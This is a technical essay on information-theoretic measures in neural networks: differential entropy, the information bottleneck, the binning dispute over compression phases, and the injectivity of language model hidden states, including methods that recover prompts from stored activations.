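If the terms are finite, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X). In a deterministic network, X fixes T at a single point, so h(T|X) is negative infinity. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) derives the infinite mutual information this way. Dropping the infinite term and reporting h(T) alone does not solve the problem. H(T) is the right answer for discrete variables, but h(T) lacks the properties that make H(T) a measure of information.

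Differential entropy can be negative. A variable that is uniform on an interval of length a has a differential entropy of log₂ a, which is 0 bits for length 1 and −1 bit for length 1/2. Differential entropy also depends on scale. Doubling a variable with d dimensions adds d bits, because the same probability spreads over 2ᵈ times the volume. If an engineer doubles the outputs of a 512-unit layer and halves the weights applied to them, the network computes the same function, but the layer's differential entropy, if finite, rises by 512 bits.

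The general rule follows from how a map changes densities. If f is differentiable and invertible, and J(x) is its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives at x, then the density of T = f(X) at f(x) is p(x) / |det J(x)|. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging gives

h(f(X)) = h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|].

The last term measures how much f stretches or squeezes space on average. For the tanh neuron, the Jacobian is the single number w(1 − tanh²(wX)). The table compares four weights, with all values in bits. In the last two columns, X is uniform between −1 and 1, so h(X) = 1 bit.

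| Weight w | Mutual information, eight inputs | Mutual information, continuous X | Differential entropy of T, continuous X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | 3 | ∞ | −2.33 |
| 1 | 3 | ∞ | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3 | ∞ | −8.22 |

If w grew from 0.1 to 10 during training, the differential entropy would rise and then fall by almost 9 bits, even though the output T would determine X exactly throughout.

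*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) overlooks this dependence on scale. Its appendix states that, by the data processing inequality, a deterministic function can only decrease differential entropy, and concludes that h(X) ≥ h(Z0) ≥ h(Z1) and so on through the layers. Doubling and the tanh neuron are both counterexamples. If X is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, then h(X) = −2.32 bits, and a tanh neuron with w = 10 raises this to 0.56 bits. The correct rule follows from the change-of-variables formula for densities, which the appendix gives in its next part.

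The mistake comes from carrying over a discrete result. The data processing inequality is about mutual information, and it says that I(X;X) ≥ I(X;f(X)). For discrete variables these two quantities are H(X) and H(f(X)), so entropy cannot increase. For continuous variables with an injective f, both are infinite and nothing follows about h. The correct statement for a differentiable map between spaces of equal dimension, when the terms are finite, is

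h(f(X)) ≤ h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|],

with equality when f is injective, apart from a set of probability zero. Postels and colleagues use their inequality to argue that uncertainty estimates from deeper layers are less conservative, meaning less likely to flag an input as unlike the training data. They also found this pattern in experiments, which do not depend on the inequality.

Cvitkovic and Koliander move the Jacobian term to the other side and define conserved differential information as

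C(X,f(X)) = h(f(X)) − E[log₂ J_f(X)],

where J_f is |det J| for maps between spaces of equal dimension and a generalisation of it for maps to fewer dimensions. Subtracting the stretch cancels the effect of doubling, so what remains can register merging. If X is uniform between −1 and 1, then C(X,|X|) is 0 bits compared with h(X) = 1 bit, and the missing bit is the sign of X. For an invertible f, however, C equals h(X). The tanh neuron therefore scores 1 bit for every nonzero w. The measure is finite, but it is constant again.

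### When the input determines the target

Some problems remain even when every quantity is finite. The information bottleneck method looks for a representation T that has little mutual information with the input X and a lot with a target Y, such as a class label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, examined the case where Y is a function of X, which holds in any dataset where each distinct input has one label. Their results also apply to noisy representations, and they stress that these results are unrelated to the problem of infinite mutual information.

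For any T computed from X alone, I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T), by the data processing inequality, and I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y). When Y is a function of X, both limits can be reached, so the largest possible I(Y;T) rises one bit for each bit of I(X;T) until it reaches H(Y), and then stays flat.

*Varying β in the usual objective does not trace the trade-off.* Researchers normally maximise I(Y;T) − βI(X;T) and vary β to get different degrees of compression. Because of the two limits, this objective cannot exceed (1 − β)H(Y) for β between 0 and 1. The representation T = Y reaches that maximum for every such β, so changing β gives the same corner of the curve each time. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term, I(Y;T) − βI(X;T)², which gives a different optimum along the rising part of the curve for each β. They tested both objectives on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The usual objective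 gave only three solutions: no compression, one cluster per digit, and total collapse. The squared version gave ten, six, three and one clusters as β increased.

*An optimal representation can be trivial.* Suppose a representation T equals the correct label with probability α and is blank otherwise. T has αH(Y) bits of mutual information with both X and Y, so it lies on the optimal curve, but it compresses only by randomly replacing labels with blanks. In the MNIST experiment, the network learned clusters with no evident meaning. One run with three clusters put 1 in the first, 7 in the second and the other eight digits in the third, and repeated runs grouped the digits differently.

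*The layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade prediction for compression.* If a classifier makes no errors on the data, its last hidden layer determines Y, so I(Y;T) = H(Y) there. Earlier layers have at least as much information about Y, by the data processing inequality, and no layer can have more than H(Y), so I(Y;T) is the same at every layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed that later layers trade some information about the target for compression, but the target in their experiment was a noisy function of the input. When Y is within a small ε of being a function of X, I(Y;T) can differ between layers only by an amount of order −ε log ε.

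In a deterministic network with injective layers, each layer's activations identify the example, and the example determines the label, so I(Y;T) = H(Y) even if the weights are random. An information plane plots each layer's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the target. If the 60,000 images belong to ten equally common classes, every injective layer sits at the same point on this plane, 15.9 bits for the input and 3.32 bits for the target, before, during and after training.

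## Whether language model hidden states lose any of the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all weights, no two prompts give the same hidden state at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. This holds even though normalisation removes a vector's length and attention averages over many positions. These operations merge some inputs if the inputs can be any vectors, but there are only finitely many prompts, because a prompt is a token sequence of limited length.

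### The theorem and its proof

Let r(s;θ) be the hidden state at the last position of prompt s after the final layer of a model with weights θ. Draw the initial weights from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

r(s;θ) ≠ r(t;θ) for all different prompts s and t up to the maximum length.

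The probability is over the random initial weights. Some weights do lose part of the prompt. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden states. But according to the theorem, random initialisation and training have zero probability of producing such weights.

The proof starts with one pair of prompts and the function

g(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(t;θ)‖²,

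which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, meaning that they give the same state. Every component of the model is a real-analytic function of the weights, so g is too. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros have measure zero, meaning no volume, so it is enough to find one weight setting that separates s from t.

If the weights of every layer are zero, the layers add nothing to the residual stream, so the last vector is a token embedding plus a position vector. When the prompts s and t differ in length or in their last token, this sum can be different for s and t.

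If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, let i be the first position where they differ. Keep one attention head in the first layer and set everything else in the layers to zero. Choose the head's query and key matrices so that the last position attends almost entirely to position i. Choose the value matrix and the embeddings so that the value there is zero for one prompt and not for the other. The head then adds different amounts to the two final vectors. (As written, the construction fails if t's token at position i is also the last token, but exchanging s and t repairs it.)

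So any two distinct prompts produce the same hidden state only for a set of weights with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero. If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, then with probability one no two distinct prompts produce the same hidden state.

Training could still spoil this if a gradient step squeezed a region of positive volume into the collision set. One step maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It can squeeze volume to nothing only where the determinant of its Jacobian, I − η∇²L(θ), is zero. The determinant is also a real-analytic function, so one setting where it is not zero is again enough. Nikolaou and colleagues use the all-zero weights. One of their supporting lemmas treats the second derivative of a product as zero, which is wrong (the mixed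 derivative of xy is 1), but the conclusion survives. A direct calculation at the all-zero weights gives

det(I − η∇²L) = (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ,

where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target distribution. The length of w is always less than 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size below 1. A gradient step therefore turns one distribution with a density into another, and so does any finite number of steps.

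### Which models the theorem covers

The proof requires real-analytic activation functions. GELU and SiLU, which most current language models use, are real-analytic, but ReLU is not. The proof as written also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, because they send each token to a few sub-networks using a hard cutoff, which is not analytic.

It also assumes a learned position vector added to each embedding, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models rotate queries and keys instead, and this can make two prompts collide whatever the weights are. For example, a prompt that consists of one token collides with a prompt that contains that token twice. The positions have different keys but the same value vector, and attention weights add up to one, so the average that attention computes is that vector. By induction, at each layer, every position in both prompts has the same hidden state.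 A start-of-text token, which the Llama, Mistral and Gemma tokenizers add by default, prevents this collision because its share of the attention changes with the number of repeats.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives the general rule. For a given layer and a finite set of prompts, either every weight setting has a collision or almost none does. The repeated token without a start marker is an example of the first case.

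Developers train most large language models with Adam or a variant. Adam computes each weight's step from running averages of past gradients and their squares. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers gradient descent on the full dataset or on small batches, but not Adam. von Strauss extends the result to any optimiser whose update never maps a set of positive measure into a set of measure zero. To apply this to Adam, von Strauss treats the weights and the running averages as one long vector, and asserts without a calculation that the Jacobian of the update is invertible almost everywhere.

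That argument is incomplete because Adam starts its running averages at exactly zero, so the long vector has no density at the start of training. A full proof would have to follow the weights alone. The extension also excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in large training runs. The theorem therefore makes collisions in a released model implausible but doesn't strictly rule them out.

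### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text (C4 and The Pile) and Python code from GitHub. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt at each layer and compared every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found no collisions in any model. The table gives the smallest distance between two states in four of the models.

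| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives final-layer minima of 1.274 for Llama and about 1.14 for Mistral, but the discrepancy does not affect the result. The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, and most differed only in the number of trailing blank lines.

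Hidden states get longer with depth, which stretches the distances between them, so larger distances in deeper layers do not mean that those layers retain more of the prompt. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states, they stayed roughly level across layers and model sizes. The same study found that no two of 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages produced identical states in Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

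In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3-1B, and reported over 343 billion pairs per model. That number matches Gemma, whose 262,144 tokens give about 34 billion pairs for each prompt, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only about 13 billion pairs for all ten prompts combined.

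This test covers every possible last token, but not every possible earlier token. Two prompts that differ in their last token start with different vectors at the last position, so the network only has to preserve the difference. An earlier difference has to reach the last position through attention. A smaller experiment tested this harder case with 10,000 50-token Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The last token and the predicted next word ("dog") were the same every time. The smallest final-layer distance between two prompts was still 3.5 in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

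Llama's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens, so no experiment can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The general claim therefore depends on the theorem, and the tests check that real models, which are trained with Adam and use rounded arithmetic, behave as it predicts on ordinary text. A model with random weights should also pass these tests.

### Recovering the prompt from the states at every position

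Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's hidden states. It needs the states at every position and the model's weights up to that layer. Because the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. At position t, choose a token that it has not tried there yet and append it to the tokens recovered so far.
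2. Run the model up to the chosen layer and compare the state at position t with the observed one.
3. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another token.

If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are 50,257²⁰ possible prompts of that length.

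SipIt usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradient descent to choose which token to try. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector and adjusts that vector to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one. It then tries the token whose embedding is nearest to the adjusted vector.

On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 3,900 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method adapted to this task, recovered none. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per position and made no errors. Its recovery remains exact if each observed state is off by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position, so noise added for privacy must be at least this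 large to prevent exact recovery.

These results concern a different conditional entropy from the theorem's. If X is the prompt and Z(t) is the state at position t, SipIt's results show that H(X | Z(1), …, Z(T)) = 0 for the prompts it recovers. The theorem is that H(X | Z(T)) = 0, which conditions on the last state alone. SipIt has at most |V| candidates to distinguish at each step because it has already recovered the preceding tokens. A search from the last state alone would range over whole prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

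Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a related attack on GPT-2 that also reads every position. Their method finishes optimising the adjustable vector before it considers any actual token, then tests the tokens nearest to the vector. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from C4 with up to 1,000 gradient steps per token and up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

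The errors fell mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. These were search failures rather than collisions, because the wrong tokens did not reproduce the observed states. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a failed recovery than for a correct one, so an attacker could tell which recoveries had failed without seeing the original text. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt made no errors and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 to 30.6 seconds for the slower method.

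Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a system that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text and should protect the states as it would the text. Their experiments support this when someone with the model's weights can see the hidden states at every position, but do not show that anyone can recover a long prompt from its last hidden state alone.

### What follows for mutual information

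Let Z_ℓ be the last position's hidden state after layer ℓ. The first ℓ layers of a transformer are themselves a transformer, so the theorem applies to every layer. For almost all weights and any distribution over prompts,

H(X|Z_ℓ) = 0 and I(X;Z_ℓ) = H(X) for every ℓ ≥ 1.

Suppose the input is one of 1,024 equally likely prompts that all have the same length and end in a question mark. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the same for every prompt, so it carries 0 bits of information about which one was given. After the first layer it carries all 10 bits, and it still does after the last layer. Random weights give the same numbers, as they do for the injective layers of simpler networks. Exact mutual information therefore cannot rank the layers of a language model or show that the model has learned anything, and descriptions of training as lossy compression must refer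 to a coarser quantity.

For almost all weights, the theorem also proves some containment claims that don't follow from the architecture alone. The last vector at layer 20 contains all the information in the layer 10 states, for every prompt up to the maximum length. The states entering any later layer also determine the keys and values of all earlier layers. The only general way to compute these earlier activations from the later ones is to recover the prompt and run the model again.

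If the prompt's text determines a property Y, then H(Y|Z_ℓ) = 0 as well. For example, if the prompt contains a 200-digit number, the hidden state determines whether that number is prime, even in a network with random weights that cannot do arithmetic.

This limits the theorem's use in interpretability. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly write that when a probe fails to find a property of the prompt in a hidden state, it is not because the information is missing. But the theorem holds for every property in every random network, so it gives no reason to think that a trained model has computed a particular property or relies on it.

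### Finite precision

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and a computer stores only finitely many digits. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, a state takes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a token chosen at random carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Dividing one by the other gives

65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862 tokens.

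There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible hidden states, so some different prompts of that length must produce the same state. The model accepts much longer prompts, of about 131,000 tokens.

This is a counting argument, not an experimental finding. It does not identify which prompts collide, and nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish that no one would type. Collisions could also begin at shorter lengths, since the network may use only a small share of the possible states.

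For ordinary text, the same reasoning gives a bound on the conditional entropy. The state cannot carry more than 65,536 bits, so

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − 65,536.

If encoding English with a model takes 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token, as Magarshak estimates, a text reaches 65,536 bits, the capacity of one state, after roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the last state cannot identify the text even on average. The states at all positions together do not have this limit, because each new token adds at most 17 bits of information and another 65,536 bits of storage.

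### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Engineers often quantise a model, rounding its numbers to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding the weights affects collisions differently from rounding the activations.

The theorem does not strictly apply to rounded weights, because the possible rounded settings form a finite grid, which has measure zero. But rounding only gives the model a different weight setting, and the model can still compute its activations at higher precision, so rounding does not by itself force two prompts to share a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance between final-layer states increased in every case, including from 1.27 to 2.28 for Llama at 4 bits. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts from the 4-bit versions of Llama and Mistral.

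Rounding can make activations collide by sending nearby states to the same value. Von Strauss saved the states of several models at full precision and then rounded each coordinate to evenly spaced levels. There were no collisions at 8 bits, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

At 4 bits per coordinate, a state of 4,096 numbers still has 16,384 bits, and identifying one of 100,000 prompts takes fewer than 17, so the counting argument does not explain these collisions. They result from how the states fill the available space. The experiment used one set of levels for a whole layer and spaced them to fit the largest coordinate of any prompt. At 4 bits, any coordinate smaller than a fifteenth of that maximum becomes zero, so a few very large coordinates can erase the differences in all the others. Von Strauss notes that finer scaling could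 reduce the damage.

The separation margin m, the smallest distance between the states of two different prompts in a set, shows how much disturbance the states can tolerate. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. If the two closest states each move by exactly m/2 towards each other, they collide, so m/2 is the precise limit. Rounding with a step of δ moves each of d coordinates by at most δ/2, and the whole state by at most √d × δ/2. It therefore cannot cause a collision if

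δ < m/√d.

For Llama's 4,096 coordinates, the largest coordinate must therefore be below about 2m at 8 bits and below about m/8 at 4 bits. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition agrees with the absence of collisions at every layer, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. Meeting the condition in these experiments does not guarantee the absence of collisions, because the margin used was the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, which is more stable than the minimum distance and usually larger.

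A second measure, the co-Lipschitz constant, divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts have different tokens. Von Strauss took a low percentile of this ratio over 50,000 random pairs. The percentile fell as prompts got longer, which von Strauss interprets as the model packing long prompts more tightly. Much of the fall may come from the definition, because two random texts differ at almost every position and so the divisor grows with prompt length. The ratio would shrink even if the distances stayed the same.

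Unlike exact mutual information, both measures can vary between models. When corrected for the length of the states, margins were larger in Llama models than in Qwen models at comparable depths. But neither measure tracked learning in the one training run that von Strauss followed, that of a small GPT-2 trained from scratch. The corrected margin stayed near 0.2 and the corrected ratio near 0.002 throughout.

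### Recovering the prompt from the last state alone

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a prompt a trained decoder can reconstruct from the last position's final hidden state. Badger froze each model and trained a second network, usually of the same size and design, to reproduce the prompt's tokens from that vector. Badger counted a model as invertible only if someone could find an accurate decoder within about 96 hours on a V100, an older data-centre GPU.

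The share of tokens that the decoders recovered fell steeply as prompts got longer.

| Prompt length in tokens | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 | 5.3% | 5.6% |

Badger also trained small transformers to test this. With 512-token prompts, a decoder recovered 4.67% of the tokens from an untrained transformer and 5.01% from one trained to predict the next token. A decoder for an untrained masked mixer, which has a different design, also recovered 4.67%. The match suggests that the decoders for untrained networks had learned to ignore the vector and guess common tokens.

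The results were much better for autoencoders, networks trained to compress a text into one vector and reproduce it. A new decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a transformer autoencoder and 77.0% from a masked mixer. This shows that the method can extract a long prompt from a single vector if the encoder stores the information in a form that a decoder can learn to read.

The low decoding accuracy in Badger does not establish its conclusion that the hidden states of language models contain little information about the input, if information is meant in Shannon's sense. The accuracy shows only what one decoder learned within one training budget, and Badger accepts that practically every model gives distinct outputs for distinct inputs in a finite dataset. A lack of space does not explain the low accuracy either. Badger's tokenizer had about 8,000 tokens, so a 512-token prompt needs at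 most about 6,700 bits, and a vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192.

Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep the rest in a recoverable form. The scores are consistent with this. A decoder could recover about a third of the prompt from the autoencoder's vector and hardly any from the language model's or the untrained transformer's, even though H(X|Z) is zero for all three in exact arithmetic.

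## Making the quantity finite with bins, noise or quantisation

Suppose a neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where X takes the eight values ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75 with equal probability. For any nonzero weight w, the eight outputs differ, so I(X;T) is 3 bits. We then split the output range from −1 to 1 into four equal bins and keep only the label of each output's bin.

At w = 0.1, all eight outputs lie within 0.18 of zero. Four fall in the bin just below zero and four in the bin just above it, so the binned mutual information is 1 bit. At w = 1, the positive inputs give 0.24, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. One falls in the inner bin and three in the outer bin, and the negative inputs mirror them, which gives 1.81 bits. At w = 10, every output is above 0.98 or below −0.98, so the estimate is 1 bit again.

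If w grows steadily during training, the estimate therefore rises and then falls, even though the output identifies the input throughout. The pattern also depends on the number of bins. The table gives the estimates in bits.

| Bins between −1 and 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.81 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 1.81 |
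| 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Exact real numbers | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 4 or 16 bins the estimate rises and falls, with 64 it only falls, and with 2 it stays constant. The loss in the 32-bit row would be real in a network that uses 32-bit numbers, because the outputs for the two largest inputs both round to exactly 1.

### What each method measures

Bins, noise and low-precision arithmetic are all forms of coarse-graining. Each makes nearby activations indistinguishable, so the result depends on the distances between activations, unlike exact mutual information.

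Binning replaces the activations T with a bin label Q(T). In a deterministic network the label is a function of the input, so I(X;Q(T)) = H(Q(T)), which measures how evenly the activations spread over the bins. A layer of d units with m bins each has mᵈ cells, so this entropy is at most d log₂ m bits.

The researcher chooses the bin edges as well as the number of bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tried bins evenly spaced in the neuron's input wX instead of its output. On the output scale, these bins are narrow near −1 and 1, where tanh squeezes its values together. With these bins, the estimate for a single tanh neuron kept rising as the weight grew.

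The alternative is to add independent Gaussian noise Z, with standard deviation σ, to the activations T and compute I(X;T+Z). Two activations many σ apart then count as different, and two much closer than σ count as nearly the same.

The hidden choice is the size of σ relative to the activations. Take a linear network that multiplies a standard Gaussian input by w₁/c and then by cw₂. The output does not depend on c, but the mutual information at the hidden unit is

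I(X;T+Z) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)).

With w₁ = σ = 1, this is 0.5 bits when c = 1 and 3.33 bits when c = 0.1. Saxe and colleagues use this example, without the factor of ½, to show that networks that generalise identically can have very different scores.

Noise or binning that exists only in the analysis also breaks the data processing inequality between layers. If the second layer multiplies the first layer's activations by ten, its activations are further apart, so the same noise or bin width makes fewer of them indistinguishable. The noisy or binned copy of the second layer can then carry more information about the input than that of the first. The inequality does not rule this out, because the network computes the second layer from the first layer's exact activations, not from their noisy or binned copy.

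A quantised network rounds its activations to a few values as it runs, so later layers never receive the finer differences. The mutual information between the input and a layer's rounded activations T is H(T). The precision is part of the network's design, so the researcher has no bins to choose and the result describes that network. Rounding the activations of a finished full-precision network is ordinary binning.

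### The information plane dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based a theory of why deep learning works on binned estimates. They trained tanh networks on their 12-bit patterns, sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and plotted every layer on the information plane throughout training. The layers followed similar paths from each of 50 random initialisations. The researchers called the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the fitting phase, when the layers gained information about the label. They called the following thousands of epochs the compression phase, when the layers slowly lost information about the input.

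They believed that compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random batch of examples. Around epoch 350, the average gradient became small compared with its variation between batches, and information about the input began to fall at about the same time. They inferred that the weights were then diffusing randomly, and that this increased H(X|T). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that no rigorous derivation supported this explanation.

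In one of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original results, compression seemed to hurt generalisation. When networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed much of the overfitting to compression.

In a critique first published in 2018, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation at any point in training into 100 bins. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST, using Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 instead of bins.

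The single neuron illustrates their explanation. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so a network that starts with small weights must enlarge them to compute anything nonlinear. As the weights grow, its activations first spread out and then pile up at −1 and 1. ReLU is flat on one side only. With the same eight inputs and bins of width 0.5, a ReLU neuron scores 0 bits at w = 0.1, 1.55 at w = 1 and 2 at w = 10, and stays at 2 for larger weights. Two other activation functions fit the pattern. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none.

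Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause and the proposed benefit.

- They trained networks on all examples at once, which removes the randomness from the updates. Tanh networks compressed just as much. The change in the gradients also occurred in ReLU networks that never compressed.
- A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted and still compressed. Linear networks did not compress, whether they generalised well or badly.
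- In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's total information about the input rose during training. Its information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while the network was still learning the relevant ones.

The last experiment is consistent with part of the original intuition. A network can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the input without reducing its total information about the input, so the change may not appear in the information plane.

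*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022) recounts the dispute over the critique by Saxe's group. During the critique's public review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression in its ReLU networks. A third group then applied its own estimator to the disputed ReLU example and saw both phases. Lorenzen and colleagues also use a review by Geiger to list 21 empirical studies, of which six observed a compression phase, six did not and nine had mixed results.

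Better estimation could not have settled this, because the exact mutual information was 12 bits throughout training for almost all weights. When Saxe and colleagues binned at full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, and only near the end of training, when tanh outputs became so close to −1 or 1 that the computer could not tell them apart. When they spaced the bins evenly in the neurons' inputs, the compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network.

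### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, investigated what the binned estimates had been measuring. They built networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training and use. In such a network, I(X;T) is finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

The noise had little effect at low levels. A convolutional network for MNIST made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 with a noise level of 0.05 and 51 with 0.1. At 0.2 it made 86 errors, and at 0.5 about 2,200. At the lower levels, the internal representations also resembled those of the network without noise.

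Goldfeld and colleagues showed how compression arises by training a single noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. With a noise level of 0.01, the mutual information rose as the four outputs moved apart, then dropped twice, near epochs 1,000 and 10,000, as the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 merged near −1. With much larger noise, those three outputs were never distinguishable, so the mutual information rose as the two classes separated and did not drop afterwards.

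The 12-bit tanh network behaved the same way. With a noise level of 0.005, information in the fifth layer began to fall around epoch 80, when activations from the same class started to cluster. The noise level seems arbitrary, but doubling it to 0.01 made the compression very mild, even though the clusters still formed.

These experiments also weakened the evidence for a link between compression and generalisation. When the researchers pushed the weight matrices towards having perpendicular rows of equal length, few units saturated, no tight clusters formed and compression almost vanished. This network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The test loss of the network that compressed also began to rise after about epoch 3,200.

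Saturation is only one way that clusters form. A linear version of the 12-bit network compressed when its activations clustered, and so did a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU. The ordinary ReLU network hardly compressed, because some activations merged at zero but others spread out without limit, which offset the merging. The activation function therefore influences compression but does not determine it. Shwartz-Ziv's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, also lists several studies that found no compression with ReLU.

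Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering. H(Q(T)) is high when activations are spread evenly over many bins and low when they are concentrated in a few. In the 12-bit network, H(Q(T)) rose and fell with the true mutual information in the noisy version, although the values differed.

Binning fails to measure clustering in wide layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, just two bins per unit gave nearly every one of 10,000 images its own pattern, so the estimate stayed near log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits in every layer and epoch. Yet after one epoch, activations in the two fully connected layers were clearly closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

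### Dropout and quantised networks

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, is a more common source of noise, but it does not make mutual information depend on the weights. Suppose a layer of d tanh units drops each unit independently with probability p. For discrete inputs and almost all weights, a single surviving unit identifies the input. The information is lost only if every unit drops out, so

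I(X;T) = (1 − pᵈ) H(X).

For three units, p = 0.5 and a 12-bit input, this is 10.5 bits whatever the network has learned. For a continuous input it is infinite.

Some versions of dropout multiply each activation by a continuous random factor instead. The mutual information is then usually finite and depends on the weights. The noise scales with the activation, so doubling a layer's outputs doesn't change the mutual information. With either kind of dropout, the value describes the network during training, because developers normally switch dropout off afterwards.

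Lorenzen and colleagues used quantisation to measure information without binning the activations afterwards. They trained the 12-bit network with each activation rounded to one of 256 values, evenly spaced between the layer's smallest and largest activations. There are only 4,096 possible inputs, so they could calculate H(T) exactly.

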